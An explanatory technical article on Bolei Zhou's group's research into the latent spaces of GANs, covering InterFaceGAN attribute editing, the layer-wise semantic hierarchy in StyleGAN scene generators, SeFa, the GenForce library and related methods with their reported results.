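# Bolei Zhou's work on interpreting the latent space of GANs: InterFaceGAN, the semantic hierarchy and SeFa

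## What a latent code is and what Zhou's group set out to find

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes images out of random numbers. One neural network, the generator, produces the images and learns by competing with a second, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. By 2018 the best GANs could produce convincing faces and rooms, but their developers could not explain where in the network a smile or a window came from. Bolei Zhou, then at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, worked on that problem with his group from 2019 to 2021.

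Most of this work appears in three papers. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019), first posted in July 2019 with Yujun Shen as lead author, presented InterFaceGAN, a method for editing a named attribute of a face, such as age. In November of that year, Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019) turned to pictures of rooms and buildings in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*. They asked which concepts a generator controls, and in which of its layers. Ceyuan Yang and Shen share first authorship. *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (Shen and Zhou, 2020) followed in July 2020 and introduced SeFa, short for semantic factorization, which finds ways to edit an image without using any labels.

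### From random numbers to a picture

After training, the generator is a fixed function $G$ that turns a latent code $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The code is a list of numbers (usually 512) drawn at random, and the set of all possible codes is the latent space. The same code always produces the same image, and a slight change to the code changes the image slightly.

The original training objective, as Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, write it, is

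$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the chance that picture $x$ is real. Training moves the discriminator's weights so as to raise this quantity and the generator's so as to lower it. Nothing in the formula mentions smiles or windows. Engineers usually discard the discriminator afterwards, so whatever the system has picked up about such things has to be in the generator.

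Generators differ in where they receive the code. The simplest design is PGGAN (progressive GAN), which Karras, Aila and colleagues introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Its first layer turns the code's 512 numbers into 512 grids of 4 × 4 values. Each grid in a layer is called a channel, or unit. Later layers double the resolution eight times, up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. Only the first layer receives the code, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output as its input.

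StyleGAN, from Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, has two latent spaces. The random code $z$ belongs to the Z space. An eight-layer mapping network turns it into a second list of 512 numbers, $w$, which belongs to the W space. The picture itself starts from a 4 × 4 grid of learned constants that is the same for every image. What varies is $w$, which reaches all 18 layers, each through its own affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant). The result is a scale $y_s$ and an offset $y_b$ for every channel. The layer shifts and rescales the channel's values $x_i$ to zero mean and unit variance, and then applies them:

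$$y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Each scale and offset affects only one convolution, because the next layer normalises again and applies its own. This lets users edit $w$ at some layers and leave it unchanged at others. StyleGAN also adds random noise at every layer, but this changes only details such as the placement of individual hairs.

Karras and colleagues had a reason to expect less entanglement in W than in Z. Entanglement means that an edit meant for one attribute also changes another. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. Random codes in Z follow a fixed distribution and each has to yield a plausible face, so training bends the space until the missing combination takes up no room in it. Moving along a straight line through Z may then change hair length and masculinity together. The distribution of W is not fixed in advance, so the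 mapping network can undo much of the bending. The bending matters for Zhou's methods because they all move along straight lines.

Brock and colleagues' BigGAN makes pictures of a class that the user chooses from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It splits $z$ into chunks, one per resolution, and joins each chunk to a learned list of numbers that stands for the class. The joined list sets the scales and offsets at that resolution. This design was meant to let the code act directly on both coarse and fine features. The gain was modest, about 4% in performance and a further 18% in training speed. Shen and Zhou treat BigGAN as a combination of the other two designs because its code enters both at the start and at each later layer.

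### Directions, boundaries and the edit rule

Zhou's papers all edit an image by the same rule:

$$z' = z + \alpha n$$

Here $n$ is a direction, a list of numbers scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move. If $n$ is the direction for smiling, a positive $\alpha$ adds a smile and a negative one removes it. In StyleGAN the same rule can act on $w$. The rule uses the same direction for every face, which is a strong claim about how a generator is organised, and much of the work tests how far it holds.

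For a yes-or-no attribute such as eyeglasses, Shen and colleagues assume that a flat boundary in the latent space separates the codes of faces with glasses from those of faces without them. The boundary consists of the points where $n^T z = 0$, and $n$, which is perpendicular to it, is the direction to move in. To find $n$, they label generated faces with an image classifier and train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the corresponding codes, a standard algorithm for finding the flat surface that best separates two labelled groups.

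Re-scoring measures whether an edit worked. An age classifier scores a batch of faces before and after a move along the age direction, and the changes in score are averaged. Any change in a gender classifier's scores on the same pairs is a side effect. In the procedure of Yang and colleagues, the same classifiers also supplied the labels, so a large change shows that the edit affects the classifier's score, but a person might still see little difference.

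All this works on pictures that the generator made, whose codes are on record. A real photograph has no code. GAN inversion supplies one by looking for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $\ell$ measures the difference between two images. With the code of a real portrait in hand, adding the smile direction makes the person in it smile. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, a survey that Zhou co-wrote, describe a trade-off between quality and time. An encoder, a network trained to predict the code from the photograph, is fast but sometimes loses the person's identity. Searching for the code by optimisation reproduces the photograph better and costs much more computation. The problem is not peculiar to GANs: *Image Inversion* (2025) also covers diffusion models, a later kind of generator that makes a picture by removing noise step by step.

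### From units to directions

The idea behind the edit rule predates 2019. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, borrowed a test from research on word representations, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is closest to the vector for "queen". They tried the same arithmetic on the latent codes of faces. The results were unstable with one example face per concept, but became consistent when they averaged the codes of three. The same arithmetic on pixels gave only a noisy overlap. They also built a "turn" vector from the averaged codes of faces looking left and faces looking right, and adding portions of it to random codes turned the heads in other pictures. That vector is a direction in Zhou's sense, though it came from a handful of chosen examples and the evidence for it was a figure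 of sample images.

The same paper contains an early version of a different approach, which changes the network's internal activity. Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated samples and fitted a simple classifier to find which channels of a late layer respond to windows. They then switched off the 200 channels the classifier identified. The new bedrooms the network generated mostly had no windows, and often had doors or mirrors in their place.

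Bau, Zhu and colleagues, including Zhou, made that second approach systematic in *GAN Dissection* (2018). They studied PGGANs trained on scenes. For each unit, they compared the area where it is active with the area that a segmentation network (one that assigns every pixel to an object) marks as, say, table. They scored the match by dividing the overlap of the two areas by the area covered by at least one of them, and one unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables. Such a match is only a correlation, so they also set groups of units to zero, or to a fixed value, and measured how much of the object vanished or appeared.

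Turning off 20 of 512 units in a generator of conference rooms removed most of the people, curtains and windows, while tables and chairs shrank but remained. Bau and colleagues suggest that training forced the generator to include chairs because they define a conference room. Turning on door units added doors to buildings, each in a size and style that suited its wall, but did not add doors to the sky or trees. Annotators also identified 20 units that caused visible flaws. Turning these off lowered the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14.

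Units work well for studying objects but poorly for anything without an outline. Yang and colleagues make roughly this complaint, that a study of a scene's objects alone leaves out its layout, lighting and colour scheme. A segmentation network cannot draw a region for "indoor lighting", or for old age in a face, so the matching step has no region to compare with a unit.

The layer-by-layer results in *GAN Dissection* support this. Just after the code enters the network, almost no unit matches an object, and the two exceptions tend to match ceilings. The information about objects must still be there, because the later layers have no other source for it. It is probably spread over many units. A direction is a weighted combination of all the numbers in the code, so it can capture a concept that no single number represents.

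The group gave up some spatial precision, because a latent direction acts on the whole image, whereas a user of GAN Dissection can brush the spot where a tree should go. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (Zhou, 2021) still lists aligning the latent space with regions of the image as future work.

The group's questions about directions are clearest in *InterFaceGAN*, the longer version of the face paper. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) ask what in a code determines whether the face is an elderly man or a young woman, and how such attributes relate to one another. They also ask whether an edit leaves the person recognisable and whether the method works on real photographs.

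### Zhou's case for interpreting generators

In a 2021 book chapter, Zhou gives two reasons for this research. The first is that researchers know little about how the layers of a generator build a realistic image from a random vector. The second is that a plain generator gives its user no way to control the image, such as by changing the lighting in a bedroom or putting a smile on a face. Zhou pairs the same two aims in a January 2021 lecture, *Interpretable latent space and inverse problem in deep generative models*. In a 2021 conference tutorial, *Interpreting Deep Generative Models for Interactive AI Content Creation*, Zhou discusses putting a human in the loop.

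In practice, one experiment serves both aims. Yang and colleagues count a concept as captured by the generator if moving the code can change it, so a successful edit also shows what the generator can vary. It shows less about how the layers produce the change.

Zhou sorts the methods of the field by where the human meaning comes from:

- **Supervised** methods take it from labels or trained classifiers. InterFaceGAN and the semantic-hierarchy work belong here, and so does GAN Dissection, because it relies on a segmentation network.
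- **Unsupervised** methods, SeFa among them, look for directions that change the image a great deal and leave a person to name them afterwards.
- **Embedding-guided** methods take it from text. They use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image–text pairs that can measure how well a picture fits a sentence. Zhou's example is StyleCLIP, which searches for a code whose image fits the typed description, with penalties that keep the result close to the original picture and person.

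None of the group's three papers falls under the last heading, which Zhou calls "zero-shot" in the tutorial. He also places OpenAI's DALL·E there, although it is a text-to-image generator and not a way of interpreting an existing generator.

Zhou concludes in the chapter that supervised methods give the best edits where labels or classifiers exist, and that the other two approaches still have trouble changing one thing at a time. By that judgment, the group's newest method, SeFa, produces worse edits than its older ones. But SeFa needs no labels, which is useful for a generator of cats or anime characters, where someone would have to define the attributes and annotate many images before using a supervised method.

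### GenForce

The group published this work under the name GenForce, which covers both a project page and a software library. The page, *Research Initiative on Generative Modeling*, lists the papers. The library, from 2020, is written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. It trains and evaluates GANs, supplies pretrained models, converts models from other codebases and can train encoders for GAN inversion.

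Shen wrote the models and the controllers that manage a training run, Yinghao Xu the runner and the loss functions, Yang the data loader, and Jiapeng Zhu the evaluation metrics. The contributor list gives Zhou's role as "cheerleader". The installation instructions specify Python 3.7, PyTorch 1.7 and CUDA 10.0 (Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards). They use that version of CUDA so that model conversion can use TensorFlow 1.15. Anyone running the library now has to recreate an environment from around 2020. The code that finds directions is kept outside the library, in separate repositories for InterFaceGAN, the semantic-hierarchy work and SeFa, which the project page links to.

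The group's later generative work moved on to diffusion models. GenForce lists FreeControl and Ctrl-X, both from 2024. They let users control the spatial structure of text-to-image output, and Ctrl-X also lets them control its appearance. The 2025 entries are about people in motion. One project learns from web videos to generate pedestrian movements, and another reconstructs people together with the scenes around them.

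## Editing a named attribute with InterFaceGAN

InterFaceGAN works on a trained generator without changing its weights, so only the image classifier and the linear SVM need training.

### From 500,000 faces to one direction

Shen and colleagues applied the method to five attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. The steps are the same for each:

1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate a face from each. The number is large partly because PGGAN seldom produces glasses.
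2. Score every face with a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, after training it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with attribute labels. The network also locates the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, which show how far the head is turned.
3. For each attribute, keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The classifier makes mistakes on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces, so the rest play no part in training.
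4. Fit a linear SVM to the codes of 70% of these faces, and hold back the other 6,000 for testing.
5. Scale the boundary's normal vector to length one and use it as $n$ in the edit rule.

For PGGAN, the boundaries classified faces with the following accuracy (%):

| Test faces | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out extremes | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
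| The other 480,000 | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The first row is an easy test because it contains only faces with very high or very low scores. The second row includes all the doubtful ones. Some of its errors probably come from the ResNet mislabelling faces, and others may occur because the true boundary is curved. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes, so the figures are compatible with a flat boundary but do not establish one. The result for glasses is also weaker than it looks, because few PGGAN faces have glasses and always predicting "no glasses" would probably score well too.

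Good separation does not guarantee good editing either. A direction could predict glasses fairly well by picking out old men, who wear them more often. The edits are a better test, and many of them work. The pose boundary came from a left-or-right label, yet moving a latent code across it turns the head smoothly, even to profile views that are rare in the training photographs.

### How far a face can move

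A random code in Z consists of independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. Its position along a unit vector $n$ is $n^T z$, a weighted sum of those variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is zero and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(n^T z) = n^T I\, n = n^T n = 1$$

Position along any direction is therefore a standard normal variable, and its absolute value exceeds 5 in fewer than one in a million draws. Shen and colleagues also prove a general bound from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, but it is much looser, guaranteeing only that about 96% of codes lie within a distance of 5.

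Zhou and his coauthors limit edits to a distance of 5 from the boundary. In their gender example, the face changes convincingly near the boundary, but further out it stops looking like the same person. This is unsurprising, since training rarely used codes from that region. The limit applies to the final position, not the size of the step, so a face that starts at +3 can move only 2 units further in the positive direction but 8 in the negative one.

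### Separating age, gender and glasses

Suppose that each attribute's score is proportional to the code's position along that attribute's direction, $s_i = \lambda_i n_i^T z$, where $\lambda_i$ is the sensitivity of the score. The covariance of two scores is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, s_j) = \lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i^T\, \mathbb{E}[z z^T]\, n_j = \lambda_i \lambda_j\, n_i^T n_j$$

because $\mathbb{E}[z z^T]$ is the identity matrix for codes in Z. The standard deviations of the scores are $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$. Dividing by them leaves $n_i^T n_j$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. So the model predicts that this cosine equals the correlation between the scores.

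In PGGAN the prediction roughly holds. The cosines are 0.49 for age and gender, 0.38 for age and glasses, and 0.52 for gender and glasses. The corresponding correlations across the 500,000 faces are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.47. Pose and smile are nearly independent of the other attributes. In the longer version of the paper, Shen and colleagues found similar correlations in the training photographs, so the generator had reproduced a pattern in its data. The model behind the prediction is only an approximation, because it puts half of all faces on each side of every boundary, even for an attribute as rare as glasses.

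Conditional manipulation removes the overlap. To change attribute 1 without attribute 2, one moves along

$$n_1 - (n_1^T n_2)\, n_2$$

For example, ageing a face without changing its gender means subtracting 0.49 of the gender direction from the age direction.

With two conditions the arithmetic needs more care. Subtracting 0.38 of age and 0.52 of gender from the glasses direction would go too far, because age and gender overlap and their common part would come off twice. The result would make faces younger and more feminine. The right amounts, $x$ of age and $y$ of gender, satisfy

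$$x + 0.49\,y = 0.38, \qquad 0.49\,x + y = 0.52$$

which gives $x \approx 0.16$ and $y \approx 0.44$. The new direction, $n_{\text{glasses}} - 0.16\,n_{\text{age}} - 0.44\,n_{\text{gender}}$, is perpendicular to both of the others and has a length of about 0.84. After rescaling it to length one, each step raises the glasses score only 84% as much as before, so the same change takes a step about 19% longer.

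Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 PGGAN faces along the original, uncorrected glasses direction and then re-scored them. The glasses score rose by 0.24, the age score by 0.19 and the gender score by 0.37. By the classifier's measure, the edit did more to make faces male than to give them glasses. This can happen in the linear model too, if the gender score is more than about twice as sensitive as the glasses score.

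In the sample images, adding glasses after projection no longer changes age and gender. In one image, the hair blends into the background. Shen and colleagues think adding a condition based on a background classifier might prevent this.

### Why projection fails in W space

Long edits in StyleGAN's W space disturb the rest of the face less than long edits in Z do. But ageing a face in W can still add glasses, and projection cannot prevent this because the directions that Shen and colleagues found there are almost perpendicular to each other, which leaves almost nothing to subtract. In Z, the directions overlap, and projection keeps the glasses off.

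The derivation above relied on $\mathbb{E}[z z^T]$ being the identity matrix. This requires every number in the code to have the same variance and no correlation with the others, and the mapping network guarantees neither for $w$. If the codes have covariance matrix $C$, the covariance of two scores depends on $n_i^T C\, n_j$, which can be large even when $n_i^T n_j$ is zero. Suppose a code has two numbers, each with variance one and with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If age depends only on the first and glasses only on the second, the two directions are perpendicular, but the scores correlate at 0.8.

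This explains how perpendicular directions can coexist with correlated attributes, but not fully why the edit goes wrong. In the two-number example, raising only the first number would age the face and leave the glasses unchanged. So either the SVM has not found that direction, or the scores do not respond linearly. The first explanation is quite likely, since an SVM finds the surface that best separates old faces from young ones, and the normal vector of that surface may well have a component along the glasses direction. Shen and colleagues similarly propose that W sometimes stores age and glasses together as one "style", and that linear boundaries there may be inaccurate.

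### Identity and image quality

An edit should also leave the person recognisable. Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means less alike. In PGGAN, gender edits changed identity most (0.61) and smile edits least (0.24). Edits in StyleGAN's W space preserved identity better for most attributes, scoring 0.40 for gender and 0.28 for age, against 0.61 and 0.53 in PGGAN. Pose was an exception, at 0.46 in W and 0.41 in StyleGAN's Z space. Some of the measured change has little to do with the editing method, because turned heads and glasses make any face harder to recognise.

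The same procedure works for image quality. Shen and colleagues labelled 4,000 flawed PGGAN images by hand, trained an SVM on their latent codes and moved the codes of flawed images towards the "good" side of the boundary. In the examples they show, the flaws gradually disappear. They report no measurement of the improvement, whereas Bau and colleagues had measured the gain from switching off faulty units.

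### Editing real photographs

For real photographs, Shen and colleagues first tried both kinds of GAN inversion. Optimisation took about three minutes per image, and an encoder took less than 0.1 seconds. Inversion worked poorly with PGGAN, which tended to turn East Asian faces into Western ones. It worked much better with StyleGAN when the optimisation could choose a separate $w$ for each layer.

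In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) examined a drawback of that freedom in StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN. They optimised a single $w$, then a separate $w$ for each layer, and then the individual channel scales that the layers compute from $w$. Each change brought the reconstruction closer to the photograph but made the edits look less natural. As a compromise, they started from an encoder's output and refined it for only 50 steps.

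The second route avoids inversion. Shen and colleagues used InterFaceGAN to make pairs of synthetic faces, before and after an edit, and kept the pairs whose scores changed most. They trained pix2pixHD, a network that converts one image into another, on 10,000 pairs per attribute. They first trained it to reproduce its input and then fine-tuned it to make the edit. Blending the weights of the two versions gives edits of intermediate strength.

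These networks are fast, and they preserved identity better than the encoder did. One trained only to turn women into men could also add a moustache to a man. They edit glasses well but smiles less well, because the lips have to move. They cannot turn the head, since that would move most of the picture.

### Balancing the training faces

Some of the entanglement comes from the choice of training examples. In *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls* (2021), Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues point out that the faces with glasses in PGGAN's output are mostly old men and the faces without them are mostly young women. An SVM trained on these groups learns age and gender along with glasses.

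Their remedy is to pick training faces so that every combination of the four attributes they studied (glasses, gender, smile and age) is about equally common. In place of the SVM's normal vector, they then use the line between the average code with the attribute and the average code without it. For a glasses edit in PGGAN, the scores changed by these amounts:

| Method | Glasses | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
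| InterFaceGAN | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| InterFaceGAN with projection | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The figures differ from Shen and colleagues' because the team trained its own classifier. Balancing gives a stronger glasses edit than projection, with slightly smaller side effects. It also needed only 1,000 training faces per attribute, although the team had to generate a million images to find enough rare combinations. With 10,000 training faces, the team ran out of rare combinations and entanglement rose again.

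In StyleGAN's W space at full resolution, balanced sampling hardly helped. An age edit that moved the age score by 0.20 moved the glasses score by 0.11 with InterFaceGAN and 0.09 with balanced sampling. So biased examples explain much of the problem in Z but apparently little of what remains in W. Doubinsky and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the classifier affects both the labels and the re-scoring.

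### Single channels instead of directions

Wu and colleagues edited at a later point in the network. In StyleGAN2, each layer converts $w$ into one scale per channel, and they call the set of all 9,088 scales StyleSpace. They scored each space for disentanglement, which measures how nearly each of its numbers captures a single attribute. Out of a maximum of 1, Z scored 0.31, W scored 0.54 and StyleSpace scored 0.75.

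To find the channel for grey hair, they take 10 to 30 pictures of grey-haired people and look for channels whose values differ greatly and consistently from the population average. They don't need negative examples. When they tested 26 attributes with 1,000 examples each, 16 had at least one channel of their own. The other ten, including "young" and "chubby", had none, so editing age still requires a direction that combines many numbers.

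The team also introduced a measure called Attribute Dependency. To compute it, they edit faces that lack an attribute until the classifier's raw score for that attribute has risen by a set amount. They then average the changes in all other attributes' scores, each divided by that score's normal spread. This is fairer than re-scoring after a fixed step, where a weak edit can seem to leave other attributes alone only because it changes little overall. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, StyleSpace edits had lower Attribute Dependency than InterFaceGAN's at every strength tested.

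### Paths that depend on the face

InterFaceGAN applies the same direction to everyone. Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, instead trained a continuous normalising flow, a reversible transformation defined by a differential equation. Run backwards, it takes a face's code $w$ and its attributes $a$ and returns a new code $z_0$. Run forwards from $z_0$ with altered attributes $a'$, it gives the edited code:

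$$w' = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(w, a),\, a')$$

The path from $w$ to $w'$ can curve, and it differs between faces. For the same type of edit, the overall changes for two faces differed in direction by as much as 36°.

StyleFlow's advantage over InterFaceGAN is clearest when several edits are made in sequence. After changes of lighting, pose and expression, a face-recognition network still matched 95% of StyleFlow's results to the original person, against 30% of InterFaceGAN's. StyleFlow also had a better Fréchet inception distance, at 53.15 against 67.08 (lower is better). For a single change of expression on real photographs, the methods were nearly equal, with identity similarities of 0.964 and 0.963.

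Much of StyleFlow's gain seems to come from fitting each edit to the starting face and from training on all attributes together, which also improved the results. Shen and colleagues had suggested nonlinear models for long edits, and StyleFlow does use curved paths, but Abdal and colleagues report that a straight-line approximation of those paths still beat the competing methods. StyleFlow also restricts each edit to selected layers, though the acceptance rate was still 90% without that restriction.

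### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use InterFaceGAN when they have labels and want a simple edit. In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on monkey faces for use in behavioural research. InterFaceGAN directions changed a macaque's species, age, sex, head position and many of its expressions, including screams and blinks. The edit for yawning failed, and the team suspects poor training images or a nonlinear representation of that expression. The researchers adjusted the strength of each edit by hand and judged the results from sample images.

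Labelling remains the main burden. Vinod (2025), in *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models*, proposes using ten or fewer image pairs per attribute instead of a large labelled set. To edit glasses, for example, the method cuts them out of one photograph, pastes them onto another face, and inverts the images with and without them into latent codes. The differences between the codes give the editing direction. Age has no region to cut out, so an existing face-ageing network makes those pairs.

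In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) apply projection to a diffusion autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a diffusion model that rebuilds the image. They edited individual facial muscle movements and compared each edited face with a real photograph of the same person making the intended expression, using a structural similarity score with a maximum of 1. Plain linear directions scored 0.8125. Accounting for movements that tend to occur together raised this to 0.8233, and adding InterFaceGAN's projection against attributes such as glasses raised it to 0.8300. That last gain is only about twice the standard error of either figure. They also warn that projection can weaken an edit when two attributes actually overlap, so they choose which attributes to project out by testing.

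## Testing which concepts a generator controls and in which layers

Shen and colleagues chose five facial attributes in advance and looked for a direction for each. There is no such short list for scenes. A bedroom can be tidy, wooden, sunlit or seen from the left, and nobody knows beforehand which of these a generator can vary. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a long list of candidate concepts. For each one, they first checked whether moving the latent code changes the concept, and then which layers have to receive the moved code. Zhou later called the method HiGAN.

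### Can the generator change the concept?

Yang and colleagues used the published StyleGAN model for bedrooms and trained seven more. Six produce a single type of scene, such as kitchens or bridges, and the seventh mixes bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. The first test has four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 scenes from random codes.
2. Score each scene with existing classifiers. One recognises 365 scene categories, another predicts 102 attributes such as "sunny" or "cluttered space", and a third outlines the walls of a room. A histogram of hues describes the colour scheme.
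3. For each concept, take the 2,000 scenes with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest, and fit a linear SVM to their codes, as in InterFaceGAN.
4. Draw 1,000 new codes, move each one a distance of 2 along the concept's direction, and re-score the images.

The layout label depends on where the line between two walls falls relative to the centre of the picture, so "layout" in these experiments mostly means the angle from which the viewer sees the room.

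The last step gives each concept $i$ a score:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(F_i(G(z^k + \lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z^k)),\, 0\big)$$

$F_i$ is the classifier for the concept, $K$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 2. A high score means moving along the direction often raises the classifier's output by a large amount.

The fourth step is necessary because an SVM can find a boundary for a concept that the generator cannot produce. In the bedroom model, nearly all attributes had similar SVM accuracy, and even the worst, "railroad", reached 72.3%, although the bedrooms contain no railroads. The attribute classifier gives some bedrooms a slightly higher railroad score than others, perhaps because of long parallel lines, and the SVM can learn to predict that difference from the code.

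Counting how often an attribute occurs works no better. The most common attributes in the bedroom model were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area", which are true of nearly every bedroom and so cannot be edited. Ranking by $\Delta s$ instead identified "wood" and "indoor lighting", along with the less common "cluttered space".

The rankings for the other models are also plausible. "Sunny" scored high for all the outdoor scenes and "lighting" for all the indoor ones. "Boating" appeared in the ranking for bridges, "eating" for kitchens and "socializing" for restaurants. Eating and socializing are things people do in a room, so the edits probably change furnishings that the classifier associates with those activities.

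### What the score leaves out

$\Delta s$ ignores every image whose score falls. Suppose a direction raises half the images by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. Its average effect is zero, but $\Delta s$ is 0.1, the same as for a direction that raises every image by 0.1. In general, for a change $x$ in the classifier's score,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(x, 0)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[x] + \mathbb{E}[|x|]\big)$$

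The score gives equal weight to the average change and to the size of the changes regardless of their sign, so an edit that disturbs the image at random still gets a positive score. Reporting the plain average as well, or comparing each direction with random directions of the same length, would fix this.

A probability can't exceed 1, so if the classifier already gives "enclosed area" a probability of 0.98, no edit can add more than 0.02. This helps filter out attributes that are always present, but it could also hide one that is nearly always present and easy to remove. Moving in the opposite direction and measuring the drop in probability would catch such cases.

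I doubt that the bias overturns the main rankings, since the published edits for high-scoring attributes visibly do what their labels promise.

The bias matters more for comparisons between layers, because an edit at the wrong layer can change the image randomly and still receive a positive score.

### Which layers carry which concept

The StyleGAN paper had noted that the codes fed to successive layers control an image from coarse to fine. Yang and colleagues objected that nobody had shown what "coarse" and "fine" meant in human terms. They named four levels (layout, objects, attributes and colour scheme) and measured which layers affect each one.

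StyleGAN allows edits at single layers, so Yang and colleagues computed $\Delta s$ for each of the 14 layers of the mixed indoor model. Layout responded most to edits in layers 0–1, objects in layers 2–5, attributes in layers 6–11 and colour scheme in layers 12–13.

They also showed people the results of edits at different layers and asked which layers suited each concept best, with 20 people per concept. The answers (%) were:

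| Layers chosen | Layout | Objects | Attributes | Colour scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 95 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2–5 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 |
| 6–11 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 25 |
| 12–13 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 75 |

With 20 people, each answer counts for five percentage points, so the figures are rough. They support the order of the four levels, but not the exact layer where one level ends and the next begins. The division between attributes and colour is the least clear.

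Part of the order probably comes from the architecture. StyleGAN has two layers per resolution, so layers 0–1 work on a 4 × 4 grid, layers 2–5 on grids of 8 × 8 and 16 × 16, and layers 12–13 on the full 256 × 256 image. A 4 × 4 grid can represent the broad layout of a room but not the texture of its furniture.

Yang and colleagues also applied four directions (for layout, category, indoor lighting and colour) at only the bottom two layers. In the sample images, all four changed only the layout. At those layers, the choice of direction affects how the viewpoint moves, but even the colour direction cannot change the colours. The paper gives no measurements for this experiment.

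Choosing the right layers also reduces side effects. Moving along the indoor-lighting direction at all layers changed the objects in the room, but doing so only at layers 6–11 changed the lighting and not the objects. Choosing layers helps somewhat in W space, where projection had little to subtract. However, it cannot separate concepts that share layers. For example, increasing indoor lighting still changed the score for natural lighting.

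### Turning a living room into a bedroom

To find out how changing a room's category affects the objects in it, Yang and colleagues generated 500 living rooms with the mixed model. They moved the codes across the boundary between living rooms and bedrooms, and then across the one between bedrooms and dining rooms. A segmentation network that recognises 150 classes labelled every pixel before and after each move.

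Sofas mostly turned into beds and pillows, and beds then turned into tables and chairs. Ceilings and floors usually stayed the same. In one example, a lamp at the left edge of a living room stayed in place when the room became a bedroom. The generator seems to keep the position of the main piece of furniture but change what the piece is. The counts are of pixels, not individual objects, so they cannot show whether a particular sofa became a particular bed.

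Unlike BigGAN, the mixed model received no category labels during training. Yang and colleagues suggest that finding category boundaries afterwards could be an alternative to training with labels, although this still requires a scene classifier.

### Faces and BigGAN

Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on the 18-layer StyleGAN for faces. They moved codes in W along each attribute's direction, at all layers or at one group of layers, and recorded the average change in the attribute's score:

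| Layers edited | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0–1 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 2–3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 4–5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 6–7 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 8–17 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pose depends mainly on the first two layers, much as viewpoint does in rooms. Gender depends almost entirely on layers 2–3, while age is spread over layers 2–7, which makes sense because ageing changes both the shape of a face and its skin. The effects are not additive. For age, the effects of editing the five groups of layers separately sum to 0.75, but editing all the layers together gives only 0.54.

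Shen and colleagues attribute texture, including skin colour and background, to layers 8–17. They had no classifier for texture, so the near-zero figures for those layers do not mean that the layers have little effect.

Restricting gender edits to layers 2–3 did little to preserve identity. The identity change was 0.37, compared with 0.40 for editing all layers. The layers that control gender apparently also control much of what makes a face recognisable.

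Yang and colleagues tested BigGAN more coarsely, splitting its 12 layers into two halves. They found that edits to scene attributes worked better in the upper half than in the lower half or in all layers. This agrees with the StyleGAN result for attributes, but the test did not cover layout or colour. PGGAN can't be tested by layer because only its first layer receives the latent code.

### How far the causal claim goes

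Yang and colleagues say that re-scoring quantifies the "causality" between a layer's code and the content of the image. Zhou calls it a "counterfactual verification step". It supports a stronger claim than SVM accuracy, which shows only a correlation, because the researchers change the code and compare the new image with the original, so the edit caused the difference between them.

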